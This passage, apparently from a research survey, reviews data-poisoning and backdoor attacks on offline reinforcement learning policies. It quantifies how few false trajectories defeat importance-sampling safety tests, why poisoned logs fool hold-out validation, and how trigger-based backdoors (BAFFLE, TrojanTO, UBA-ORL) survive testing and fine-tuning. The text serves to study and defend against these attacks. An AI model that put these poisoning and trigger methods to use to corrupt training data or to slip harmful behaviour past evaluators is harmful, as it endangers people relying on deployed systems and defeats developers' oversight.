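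The attack in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* altered states and actions instead. Changing 1% of the data, by no more than 5% of the original values, reduced average return by 83% across three robot tasks and a driving simulator. The loss was 90% when the attacker could also use features from a trained network. One of the four learning algorithms imitated the recorded actions and used no rewards. In the walking task, CQL's return fell from 3,132 to 438. The paper averages its main results over 50 test episodes and does not report the spread between training runs, but seed variation is unlikely to explain such large losses across 16 combinations of task and algorithm.

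A performance test would have caught this poison much more easily than an inspection of the data. With 5% of the records poisoned, an anomaly detector achieved an average F1 score of only 12.5%, though it had scored over 87% on other kinds of data. F1 combines the share of poisoned records found with the share of flagged records that are poisoned. In the worked example, a loss of 86% would be more than four times the standard deviation of a single episode, so even one test run would usually reveal it.

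Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a wider range of losses. They trained four algorithms on the walking task under seven settings, which varied the share of data altered and the size of each change while keeping their product near 0.5%. Their attack reduced return by between 14% and 85%, while random noise never reduced it by more than 17% and often by less than 5%. The figures are averages over five seeds with no spread reported, which hardly matters for the 85% loss but makes the 14% loss difficult to interpret. Qiu and colleagues also write that the attack evades statistical detectors, but they give no detection results.

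These studies also show why a clean reference has to match the policy under test. Qiu and colleagues report a score of 1,779 for a clean policy trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline algorithm. A CQL policy that had lost 28% of its return to poison still scored 2,693, so a developer who set the pass mark using the IQL result would approve it. Published scores are not a safe reference either. Clean CQL policies for the walking robot scored 3,718 in Qiu and colleagues' study and 3,132 in the study of sequence coverage. Differences in data, code and tuning can produce a gap of that size without any poison.

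A developer with a small set of trusted records could train a reference policy on them, but less data usually means a worse policy, so the comparison would favour the suspect one. Hospitals often have only their current practice to compare with. If a clean insulin controller would keep patients' blood glucose in range 80% of the time and poisoning reduced this to 75%, the controller would still slightly outperform physicians who achieved 74%, so comparing it with them would not reveal the harm done by the poison.

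The losses are large partly because these attacks were designed to cause as much damage as possible. An attacker who wanted the policy to reach deployment would have reason to cause less. Defences can also make damage harder to detect. *ADG* (2025) tries to recover clean data before training and tests its method with 30% of the data corrupted. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes the training procedure to make policies less sensitive to corruption. If such a defence cut a 50% loss to 5%, users would be much better off, but the developer would need far more evidence to discover that anything was wrong.

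### Good policies from wrong rewards

Some policies perform well even when their training rewards were badly wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on standard datasets after replacing every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of its true value. On a hopping-robot dataset, one algorithm, ATAC, scored 84.8 with the original rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards, 92.3 with random ones and 91.5 with negated ones. The policy that had collected the data averaged 44.3.

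Their explanation involves both the algorithms and the data. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that could lead to situations missing from the data. They therefore favour policies that stay within familiar situations for a long time, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. In the hopping task, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the longest recorded episodes also tend to have the highest returns. Once the records of falls are removed, a policy that stays within the data has to keep the robot upright, regardless of the rewards. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, while the ATAC policy trained with zero rewards lasted nearly the full 1,000.

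Li and colleagues call data "positively biased" when staying within them leads to good behaviour. Roughly, the condition is that

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε

for every policy π that stays within the data and is best under one of the wrong rewards being considered. Here π* is the best policy under the true reward. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data will then lose little more than ε, even if its rewards are wrong. This does not contradict the worst-case theorem by Zhang and colleagues, because it assumes favourable data.

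The effect depends heavily on the dataset. On a more varied set of hopping records, where there were many ways to stay within the data, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the original rewards to 48.1 with negated ones. Li and colleagues had also removed the records of falls before training with wrong rewards, but the removal does not explain the difference. When they removed those records and kept the true rewards, ATAC scored 88.1 on the first dataset and 99.4 on the second. The running robot's episodes all have the same length, so a pessimistic algorithm cannot use length as a clue to quality. On one of that robot's datasets, CQL scored 57.2 with true rewards and about 43 with any of the wrong ones.

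Li and colleagues also helped the wrong-reward policies by testing policies in the real task to choose the algorithms' settings for each dataset and type of reward. A developer who tuned the policy using poisoned rewards might do worse. Still, Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they reversed every reward in a walking-robot dataset. CQL's score fell only from 81.8 to 67.7, so a developer with a pass mark of 60 would have approved a policy trained to do the opposite of what was wanted. On the hopping task, however, reversing the rewards reduced CQL's score from 85.2 to 0.7.

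A good validation score is weak evidence of clean data unless poisoned data would probably have produced a bad one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has altered the rewards, and a policy trained on clean data would pass validation 95% of the time. If a policy trained on altered rewards would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the probability of tampering to about 1%. If it would pass 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9.5%.

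The policy may still be good enough to use, because the developer measured its performance directly. But reusing the dataset as if it were verified is dangerous, because the same false rewards could do serious damage if the developer added more varied records, switched to a less pessimistic algorithm or used the dataset to estimate the value of other policies.

Li and colleagues suggest training with wrong rewards as a routine control, and their measure of positive bias does this with a simple ratio:

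estimated bias = Ĵ* / (Ĵ* − J_wrong)

Ĵ* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_wrong is the lowest return from training with zero, random or negated rewards. If the best possible return is set to 100, ATAC's results give a figure of about 12 for the first hopping dataset and 2 for the more varied one. A good score reveals less about the rewards when this figure is higher. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to screen datasets, because data that yield good policies under any reward cannot show whether a method has learned the right one.

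A developer with a trusted simulator could run this control before relying on a validation score, but it applies only to the rewards. The survival instinct keeps a policy close to the recorded states and actions, so it offers little protection if an attacker has altered them, as in the study of sequence coverage.

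## When the evaluation data are poisoned as well

A developer with a trusted simulator or a supervised trial can measure what a policy does, whatever was in its training data. Many developers have only logged data, so they train and evaluate the policy on records from the same log. If someone has altered that log, the false records can produce a bad policy and also make it score well.

### Why a random hold-out does not help

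Holding out part of the data guards against overfitting but not against poisoning, because a random split puts altered records into both parts in roughly equal proportion. A false pattern in the training data therefore also appears in the hold-out data.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 separate dosing decisions, 100 of them with an unusually high dose. The high dose works 30% of the time and the standard dose 50%. Someone then changes 50 of the high dose's failures to successes, which raises its apparent success rate to 80% and alters only 0.5% of the log. The developer trains on nine-tenths of the records and holds out the rest. About 72 of the roughly 90 high doses in the training data seem to have worked, as do about 8 of the roughly 10 in the hold-out. The trained policy selects the high dose, and the hold-out appears to confirm that choice. Ten records give a noisy estimate, but a larger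 log altered at the same rate would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

A hold-out set drawn at random from a poisoned log sometimes contains no false trajectories. If only five trajectories in the log are false, a random tenth of the trajectories has a 59% chance of containing none of them. With 50 false trajectories, the chance is about 0.5%. The developer cannot know how many false trajectories the log contains, or whether a given hold-out set contains any.

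### How few false trajectories are enough

Ozisik and Thomas studied how false trajectories affect the safety test used by Seldonian algorithms. The test approves a new policy only if a cautious estimate of its value is at least as high as the old policy's value. They assumed that the attacker knows both policies, the log and the details of the test, and can add k invented trajectories to n genuine ones. The attacker wants the test to approve a policy that is worse than the old one.

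Their measure of resistance is called α-security. A test is α-secure if, after the developer raises the pass mark by α, a worse policy still has less than the permitted probability δ of passing, whatever k trajectories the attacker adds. In other words, α is an allowance for how far the attacker can push up the cautious estimate L. A smaller α is better, and an α of zero would mean that the false trajectories made no difference. For ordinary importance sampling, Ozisik and Thomas derived a sufficient value:

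α = b · [ k/(n+k) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n+k)) ]

Here b is the largest possible importance weight, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The first term in the bracket is the false trajectories' contribution to the average. The other two terms account for the slightly smaller safety margin that comes with a larger log. Since b can be very large, so can α. For weighted importance sampling, α can be slightly above 1, which gives no protection because returns never differ by more than 1.

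Ozisik and Thomas then tested this on two simulated tasks with logs of 1,500 genuine trajectories. In a small grid world, the old policy had a value of 0.797 and the new one 0.728. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the values were 0.218 and 0.145, so approving the new policy would have reduced the return by a third. With clean logs, the tests almost never approved the worse policy. With weighted importance sampling, adding a single false trajectory was enough to get it approved almost every time. Ordinary importance sampling required 49 false trajectories, or 3.2% of the enlarged log. The results were the same for both tasks.

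One poisoned trajectory can outweigh 1,500 genuine ones. Suppose the genuine trajectories have an average weight of 1 and correctly give the new diabetes policy a value of 0.145. The attacker adds one trajectory with a return of 1. With δ at 5%, the safety margin is about 0.032, and the policy passes if the last column reaches 0.218.

| Weight of the false trajectory | Share of total weight | Estimated value | Value minus margin |
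|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.146 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.198 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.487 | 0.455 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.987 | 0.956 |

A weight of about 210 would be enough. Having many genuine patients in the log offers little protection, because the estimate depends on their share of the total weight.

Ordinary importance sampling has a much larger safety margin, which is proportional to b. The false trajectories' contribution to the average is also proportional to b, so the size of the weights cancels out. The attack succeeds roughly when

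k/(n+k) > √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n+k))

With 1,500 genuine trajectories and δ at 5%, the left side first exceeds the right at k = 49, which explains why both tasks gave the same number. The formula also implies that an attacker can corrupt a larger log with a smaller share of false trajectories. The attacker would need 144 in a log with as many episodes as *Insulin4RL*, or 1.0% of the total, and 475 in a log of 150,000, or 0.3%.

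Ordinary importance sampling has such a large margin that good policies rarely pass either, so it is not the more trustworthy method. Ozisik and Thomas attribute the weighted version's fragility partly to its accuracy. Its estimates for the two policies are close to their true values, so a small shift in the estimates is enough to reverse the policies' order.

Finding the false trajectory is also hard because the developer doesn't know exactly how patients respond to treatment, so an invented record can look like a rare but genuine event. A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper suggested that a model of the environment might expose trajectories that are inconsistent with the rest, which could catch crude inventions. A dominant weight is only weak evidence of tampering, since one can arise without it, as in the sepsis study by Lee et al. The problem can also occur without an attacker. Ozisik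 and Thomas point out that an insulin pump with the wrong settings could produce 49 bad trajectories in a morning.

### Capping the weights

Their remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps importance weights at a limit c. The developer chooses an acceptable α and states the largest number of false trajectories the log might contain. For ordinary importance sampling, c is α divided by the bracketed term in the formula above. With 1,500 genuine trajectories, δ at 5% and α at 0.1, c is about 148 if the developer allows for one false trajectory, 15 for ten and 3 for 49.

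Capping helped considerably in the experiments, in which Panacea received the true number of false trajectories. With weighted importance sampling and α at 0.01, getting the worse diabetes policy approved took 65 false trajectories instead of one, and the attack on the grid world never succeeded, even with about 150. With ordinary importance sampling, no attack succeeded at an α of 0.1, but the benefit shrank as α increased. At 0.5, the worse policy passed with 59 false trajectories in the diabetes task and 68 in the grid world. At 5, it took 49 and 50, hardly better than with no cap.

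A low cap protects against poisoned data, but it also reduces the weight of genuine trajectories, including those most typical of the new policy, so the cautious estimate falls and the developer keeps the old policy more often. To preserve the original guarantee, the developer must also raise the pass mark by α. In the diabetes task, where the old policy was worth 0.218, an α of 0.1 would require an improvement of about 46%.

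Panacea also requires a bound on the number of false trajectories, which the developer may have no way to obtain. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using known error rates of data-processing systems, but those rates don't measure how many records an attacker chose to add. Another reviewer of their paper noted that a realistic bound might be much easier to find in some fields than in others. If the bound is too low, false trajectories can raise the estimate by more than the developer meant to allow. For example, if the developer sets the cap at 148 to allow for one false trajectory and the log contains 49, the formula permits the estimate to rise by as much as 4.8, although no real return exceeds 1.

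The analysis takes the new policy as given. An attacker who can also influence training could make bad candidates more common, so the safety test's rare failures would become frequent.

### Small changes to genuine records

An attacker may only be able to make small changes to existing records, not add new ones. Lobo and colleagues measured how much such changes could distort five estimators on five simulated tasks, including treatment for HIV and cancer. Their attacker could see the whole dataset and knew which policy the developer was evaluating and how. In the experiments, the attacker changed only the recorded states. For the results in the table below, no change exceeded half the standard deviation of the distances between states.

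The behaviour policy was the policy under test with 5% or 10% of its actions randomised, so the log covered the relevant actions well. Poisoning the data still made some estimates useless. The table gives the error as a percentage of the estimate from the unaltered data, with 95% confidence intervals. The fitted critic minimised the squared error in the recursion for Q. Weighted per-decision sampling adjusts the weights at each step so that they sum to one.

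| Task | Fitted critic | Weighted importance sampling | Per-decision sampling | Weighted per-decision sampling | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| Grid world | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Balancing a pole | 0 | under 0.1 | over 4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Driving up a hill | under 0.1 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | under 0.1 |

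Lobo and colleagues summarise the HIV result as an error of over 340% from altering 3–5% of the states, but the caption of their results table gives the share as 1.0 without a unit, so the exact share altered is uncertain. Separate tests with 5% of the records altered also produced large errors in the HIV and grid-world tasks. An upward error of 340% would raise almost any policy's estimated value above a threshold.

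The two estimators that rescale their weights were the most robust on four of the five tasks. Lobo and colleagues suspect that rescaling limits the influence of any one record, particularly when rewards are spread evenly through an episode. Ozisik and Thomas found that one false trajectory can defeat weighted importance sampling, but they let the attacker invent a trajectory with an extreme weight. Lobo and colleagues allowed only limited changes to real trajectories. They also kept every estimated action probability in the behaviour policy at 1% or higher, which stopped individual ratios from becoming extremely large. Weighted importance sampling may therefore be a reasonable choice when attackers can make only small edits, but a poor one when they can fabricate episodes.

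No estimator was reliable on every task. On the hill-driving task, the two methods that rescale their weights failed badly while the fitted critic was almost unaffected. On the HIV task, the reverse happened. Every task had at least one estimator with an error below 1%, so a developer who ran several might notice that they disagreed. Disagreement would be a useful warning but a weak test, because estimators often disagree on clean data too. The attacks in these experiments also targeted one estimator at a time, and an attacker who expected a comparison could try to mislead several at once.

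Random changes of the same size caused hardly any error, so adding random noise to the log is a poor way to test an estimator.

### Estimators designed to resist corruption

A natural response is to replace ordinary averages with estimates that a few false values cannot move far. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) applies this idea to temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimate of a policy's value after each recorded transition. In the paper's setting, the data come from the policy under test, so there is no off-policy problem. The attacker can corrupt only rewards, and supplies each one independently with probability ε.

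They proved that the ordinary method then settles on a mixture:

V_estimated = (1 − ε)·V_true + ε·V_false

V_false is the value the policy would have if the attacker's rewards were real. Since those rewards can be any size, the attacker can produce any estimate, however small ε is. If the true value is 10 and 0.1% of rewards are false, a V_false of about 10,000 doubles the estimate. When the reward has a known range, as it does in *Insulin4RL*, a range check can prevent the largest distortions.

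Maity and Mitra's more robust version uses a median of means, which divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose 1,000 rewards average 0.5 and an attacker replaces five of them with 1,000. The ordinary average rises to about 5.5. If the developer divides the rewards into 20 groups of 50, the false values can affect at most five groups, so the median stays close to 0.5.

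*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method breaks down once half the groups contain false values. In the example, ten false rewards, each in a different group, would be enough. More groups tolerate more false values but make each average noisier, so the developer needs some idea of how many false values to expect. Maity and Mitra's algorithm therefore takes ε as an input.

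Some error remains even when ε, the fraction of false rewards, is known. Maity and Mitra proved that no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of ρ√ε/(1 − γ), where ρ is the standard deviation of the noise in the rewards and γ is the discount factor. With 1% of rewards false and γ at 0.95, this bound is about twice ρ, ignoring constants. Collecting more data of the same quality does not lower the bound.

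Other recent work relies on similar assumptions. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses a trimmed mean to limit the effect of extreme values and needs the corruption rate as an input. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for false rewards and next states but assumes that the recorded states and actions are genuine and that the data cover every combination of state and action.

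*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gives an error bound for a log with n clean samples and m outliers. When the weighted rewards have finite variance, the outliers contribute a term of order m√n/(n + m). For a single outlier, this term shrinks toward zero as the log grows. If outliers make up a constant 1% of the log, however, the term grows with n, and the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

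These methods work best when false values are extreme or spread thinly. In the dosing example at the start of this section, however, every altered record shows an ordinary success, and the attacker has concentrated all 50 on one rare dose. Most of that dose's recorded successes are false, so no way of averaging its 100 outcomes can recover the real success rate.

### Two worlds with the same log

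The earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues, that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of d·H·ε, depends on this kind of concentration. Their proof describes two environments that can produce the same log after tampering. Here is a simplified version with numbers.

If a log of 376,310 decisions, the size of *Insulin4RL*, is spread over 200 combinations of state and action, at least one combination has no more than about 1,880 records. An adversary who can change 0.1% of the log can alter 376 records, or about 20% or more of the records for that combination.

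In the first world, the familiar action earns 0.1 per decision on average and everything else earns nothing. In the second, the familiar action still earns 0.1, but in 20% of cases the rare action earns a reward of 1, so it averages 0.2. About 376 of the rare action's records therefore show a reward. The adversary changes them all to zero, which makes the log look just like one from the first world.

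A policy that always takes the familiar action is optimal in the first world, but in the second it earns 2.8 over 28 decisions when it could have earned 5.6. Always taking the rare action would be a mistake in the first world. Splitting the decisions equally between the two actions loses 1.4 in either world, and no policy can lose less than that in both. In the full proof, the data vary by chance, so the adversary's budget is not always large enough to make the two logs indistinguishable, but it is with probability at least a quarter.

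The loss grows with d because the attacker can concentrate all the altered records where data are scarcest. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary supervised learning, where robust methods can keep the error from growing with the number of features. Once d reaches 1/ε, the guarantee no longer limits the loss. If 1% of the records are altered, this happens at just 100 combinations, and patient records have far more.

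### Why the amount of poison matters

A second theorem in the same paper concerns a developer who does not know whether anyone has tampered with the log. Suppose the log covers 10,000 patients. The standard dose is recorded as working for half of the 9,900 patients who received it, and the high dose for all 100 who received it. The log may be clean and the high dose excellent, or the high dose may never work and someone may have changed all 100 failures, 1% of the log, into successes.

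A method that learns the best policy from clean data must choose the high dose. If the log is poisoned, that choice lowers the success rate from 50% to zero. A method that assumes 1% of the records may be false can avoid this by keeping to the standard dose, but it misses an excellent treatment if the log is clean. Zhang and colleagues proved that, without good coverage of all states and actions, no method can do well in both cases unless it is told which case applies. With full coverage, a suitable method can adapt without being given ε, although the loss caused by the corruption remains.

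The theorem also covers validation on the same log, because Zhang and colleagues define an algorithm as any rule that takes a dataset and returns a policy. A developer might split the log, train 20 candidates, evaluate them on the held-out part with several estimators and choose the best, or keep the old policy if none passes. That entire procedure counts as one algorithm. If the two worlds produce the same log, every hold-out and every score computed from it will also be the same.

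The developer can still avoid doing harm by always keeping the old policy. But the theorem measures how far a developer falls short of the best policy, and one who never changes policies will fall short whenever a clean log contains evidence of a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues also left open whether the loss must grow with d when the task is only to estimate the value of a given policy. Evaluation can still fail in the dosing example, because the log is identical whether a policy that always gives the high dose has a success rate of 100% or zero.

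Later work has improved the theory for cases where the amount of corruption is known. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a method that gives less weight to records from poorly covered parts of the data. When the method is given the total amount of corruption, the extra loss from corruption is nearly the lowest possible in the linear case. They left the case where the total is unknown as an open problem.

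In their experiments on simulated robots, Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the relevant setting. Across 12 combinations of task and corruption, the average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same algorithm without the weighting. But tuning requires a trustworthy way to compare settings, which a developer with only a poisoned log doesn't have. Ye and colleagues also offer a default setting that needs no tuning. It preserves the clean-data rate of learning as long as total corruption grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the share of corruption it tolerates shrinks as the log gets larger.

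### Evidence from outside the log

The argument about two worlds no longer holds when the developer can collect new data. Zhang and colleagues note that an online learner could try both actions equally often, which would remove the scarcity that the attacker exploited. In the extreme dosing example, the high dose either always works or never does, so giving it to one patient under supervision would show which is true.

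The less extreme example, in which the altered log shows a success rate of 80% and the true rate is 30%, would not require many more patients. A developer could give the high dose to 15 patients and believe the log only if it worked for at least nine. The chance of a wrong conclusion would be under 2%, whether the true rate was 30% or 80%. The developer would learn more from these 15 outcomes, which the attacker could not alter, than from the 10,000 records in the log. However, deliberately giving patients a doubtful dose may be unethical.

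Trusted historical records can serve the same purpose if they reached the developer by a route the attacker could not access, such as data from a different hospital or a copy sealed before the attacker gained access. The records must also include the actions in question. If doctors use the high dose in 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 trusted records has a 5% chance of containing no example of it, and finding 15 would take about 1,500 records. Patients at another hospital may also respond differently, so a disagreement between the two sources would not prove tampering.

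A simulator fitted to the suspect log does not help, because the theorem covers anything calculated from that log. A simulator written by somebody else can provide independent evidence, but only if its developer is trustworthy. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that a malicious developer can build a simulator that compromises the policies trained in it.

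## Harmful behaviour that appears only under a trigger

A trustworthy simulator removes the problem of poisoned evaluation data, but a policy can pass every test there and still do harm later. Average return depends only on what the policy does in the states it reaches during testing, so its actions in any other state don't affect the result. Backdoors exploit this by confining harmful behaviour to situations that contain the trigger.

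### How little a rare situation changes the average

Suppose that a clean policy π and a compromised policy π′ behave identically except in states that contain a trigger. Imagine running both from the same starting states with the same chance events. Each pair of episodes is identical until the trigger first appears, so both policies meet it with the same probability, p per episode. Their returns, G and G′, can differ only in those episodes:

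J(π) − J(π′) = p · E[G − G′ | the trigger appears] ≤ p · (G_max − G_min)

G_max and G_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. If p is 1 in 1,000 and G_max − G_min is 4,000, the policies' values differ by at most 4, even if the trigger turns the best possible episode into the worst. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 600, the average of 1,000 test episodes has a standard error of 600/√1,000, or about 19. The backdoor's largest possible effect is therefore about a fifth of the standard error.

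A developer can do better by looking for individual bad episodes. The chance that n independent episodes all miss the trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). To keep that chance below δ, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p

For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a trigger that appears in 1 episode in 10,000 requires about 30,000 test episodes. The table compares this with the number of episodes needed to detect the harm from average return alone in the same example. As in the earlier hypothesis test, the comparison assumes 5% false alarms, 90% detection and a known clean average.

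| Chance of the trigger per episode | Largest possible gap in value | Episodes to meet the trigger once | Episodes to detect the gap in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 300 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 3,000 | 193,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 30,000 | 19 million |

If a trigger is ten times rarer, a developer needs ten times as many episodes to encounter it, but a hundred times as many to detect its effect on the average.

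Conversely, after n episodes without the trigger, a developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. A test of 100 episodes, a common number in this literature, cannot rule out a trigger that appears in about 3% of episodes. Recorded data have the same limit. If a certain combination of entries in a patient's record occurs in 1 stay in 10,000, a log with as many episodes as *Insulin4RL* has about a one-in-four chance of containing no example of it.

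Encountering the trigger once may not be enough to reveal the poisoning. Clean policies fail too, so the developer may mistake a triggered crash for an ordinary failure. If the policy responds to the trigger only half the time, the developer needs twice as many episodes, on average, to see one response.

An attacker can build a rare trigger out of ordinary objects. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained an agent to navigate a grid while avoiding lava. When the lava squares formed a cross, a backdoor made the agent walk into the lava. The attacker in this study controlled the training environment and rewards rather than a fixed dataset. In 1,000 episodes from which the researchers had deliberately excluded the cross, the backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time. A developer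 who ran 1,000 random layouts and saw no cross could conclude only that crosses probably appear in fewer than 0.3% of layouts.

### Triggers that arrive after deployment

Many triggers never occur naturally, and the attacker supplies them once the policy is in use, such as by placing a printed sign beside a road. The probability p is then zero in testing, so ln(1/δ)/p is infinite and no number of ordinary episodes will reveal the backdoor. In deployment the attacker can show the trigger in every episode, so p can rise to 1 and the bound allows a loss as large as the whole range of returns.

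*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under two assumptions, a backdoored policy can take the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears in a state the attacker targets, yet have exactly the same value as the best clean policy when there is no trigger. The assumptions are that states containing the trigger lie outside the environment's normal states, and that each targeted state has a single best action. The theorem does not guarantee that a given algorithm will learn this policy from a limited amount of poison.

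If an algorithm learns the triggered behaviour, the compromised policy is as likely to pass validation as a clean one. Even a million successful episodes would therefore not change the probability of a backdoor, although they would show that the policy works well without the trigger.

### The first backdoors in offline datasets

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2019 study with the first work on backdoors in offline reinforcement learning, but that study covered only small tabular problems and simple linear control systems. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker could plant backdoors in policies trained with standard offline algorithms just by altering a dataset. The attacker publishes or edits the dataset and has no access to the environment or the training process. After developers download the data, train a policy, test it in normal conditions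 and deploy it, the attacker presents the trigger.

Gong and colleagues used four simulated tasks: controlling a hopping robot, a running robot and a walking robot, and keeping a car in its lane. They trained policies on each task with nine algorithms, including CQL, IQL and behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. They replaced 10% of each dataset with records that paired the trigger with harmful actions and high rewards. The trigger was a set of values for three velocity readings in the robot tasks and a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image in the driving task.

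Each policy's results are averages over 100 test episodes. The percentages below are on a scale from a deliberately bad policy at the bottom to the best clean policy at the top. In the triggered tests, the trigger appeared once per episode, for 20 consecutive steps.

| Task | Drop in normal conditions | Drop under the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 9.6% | 63.2% |
| Running robot | 0.3% | 53.9% |
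| Walking robot | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Driving | 0.7% | 47.4% |

The average drop in normal conditions was 3.4%. If a clean policy averaged 3,000, with the same variation between episodes as before, a developer who knew that average would need about 300 episodes to detect this drop reliably. If average scores also varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 200, the developer would detect it only about 13% of the time, even with unlimited episodes.

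A trigger that appears for twenty consecutive steps covers 2% of a full robot episode, but a robot that falls over in that time cannot recover when the trigger disappears. One hopping policy's return fell from 3,544 to 699. When the same number of triggered steps was spread evenly through the episode, the robots' returns fell by only 13% to 28%.

Gong and colleagues concluded that none of the nine algorithms was immune. Under the trigger, each algorithm lost between 44% and 65% of its return on average, although some individual policies were barely affected. IQL lost only 9% on the driving task. Another algorithm had learned so little about the hopping task that the trigger made almost no difference to its return, which was 496 without the trigger and 497 with it.

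An unusual sensor reading can disrupt a clean policy too, so the researchers also showed the triggers to policies trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, the clean policies lost 3.3% on average and the poisoned ones 27.4%. Most of the harm therefore came from what the poisoned policies had learned.

Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned policies on the genuine records that the poison had replaced, for a tenth as long as the original training. Performance under the trigger improved by 3.4% on the hopping task, 8.1% on the running task and 1.2% on the driving task, and fell by 0.9% on the walking task. This is probably because the clean records don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the policies a different response to it. Ordinary test episodes don't contain the trigger either,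 so they don't expose the backdoor. A held-out part of the poisoned log does contain it, but the false rewards there would make the harmful actions look good.

### What later studies changed

BAFFLE altered one record in ten and gave false rewards to harmful actions, and a careful developer might notice either change. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, poisoned policies by altering a smaller share of the records, in data that contained no rewards. They added a small coloured patch to 2.3% of the recorded images from a simulated car race, left the demonstrator's actions unchanged, and trained policies to imitate them.

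Across ten training runs, the poisoned policies had an average reward of 839.0, against 841.3 for clean ones, a difference about the size of its standard error. When the patch was visible, the poisoned policies accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the clean policies. Average reward stayed fairly stable until 70–80% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated were poisoned, or roughly a third of the dataset.

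The same study shows that a test can include the trigger and still miss most of the danger. Kalra and colleagues let the attacker show the patch for 100 steps per episode. Showing the patch at random moments reduced the average reward only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does little harm. The average fell to −4,732 when the attacker chose moments where accelerating was dangerous. A developer who guessed the right trigger but tried it at random times would see a loss of about 5%, which is barely detectable in the 100 episodes the researchers ran.

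Offline algorithms that learn from rewards were also vulnerable to smaller amounts of poisoned data. *CS-GBA* altered 5% of the records, choosing them deliberately rather than at random. A walking policy trained on this data with CQL scored 3,430 in normal conditions and 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps. When the same number of records was chosen at random, the triggered score was 2,972. The harm also depended on how often the trigger appeared. When it appeared every 20 steps, the policy scored 3,166 under the more damaging version of the attack.

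Dai and colleagues found limits to the earlier attacks in policies that predict the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and desired returns, much as a language model predicts the next word. Changing the rewards in the attack data had almost no effect on whether these policies learned a backdoor. In one comparison on two robot tasks, BAFFLE's trigger values never produced the intended action. This was a demanding test for BAFFLE, because the policy had to produce a specific action almost exactly and BAFFLE was designed only to lower the return.

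A training method that is insensitive to rewards can still be vulnerable to backdoors. Behavioural cloning ignores rewards, but it lost about 60% of its return under BAFFLE's triggers. Dai and colleagues also planted backdoors in sequence models after training, using a number of poisoned trajectories equal to 0.3% of the dataset. An attacker who did this would not need to alter the developer's data, so checking the log would not reveal the backdoor.

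### A backdoor that grows after a deletion request

In the studies above, a developer who knew the trigger could test for it before deployment. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that weakens even this test. The attacker contributes two batches of data containing the same trigger, one encouraging harmful actions and the other encouraging normal ones. The second batch partly offsets the first during training, so the policy responds only weakly to the trigger. The attacker later asks the developer to delete the second batch, as privacy rules may allow, and the developer retrains with the harmful batch still in the data.

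Wang and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with three algorithms. Showing the trigger for up to ten steps reduced return by 10% on average before the deletion and by about 33% afterwards. Deleting the same number of clean trajectories instead did not increase this loss of return in four of the six cases and increased it only slightly in the other two, so the retraining alone does not explain the result.

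The average includes some weak cases. An IQL hopping policy already lost 26% under the trigger before any deletion, so a developer who tested with the right trigger would probably have noticed the drop. On the walking task, one policy's score under the trigger hardly changed after deletion, from 1,822 to 1,777, while its normal score rose from 1,716 to 2,654, so much of the apparent increase in harm came from better performance without the trigger. The attack also depends on a service that lets a contributor withdraw one batch and leave the other. A developer who removed everything from that contributor would remove the backdoor data too.

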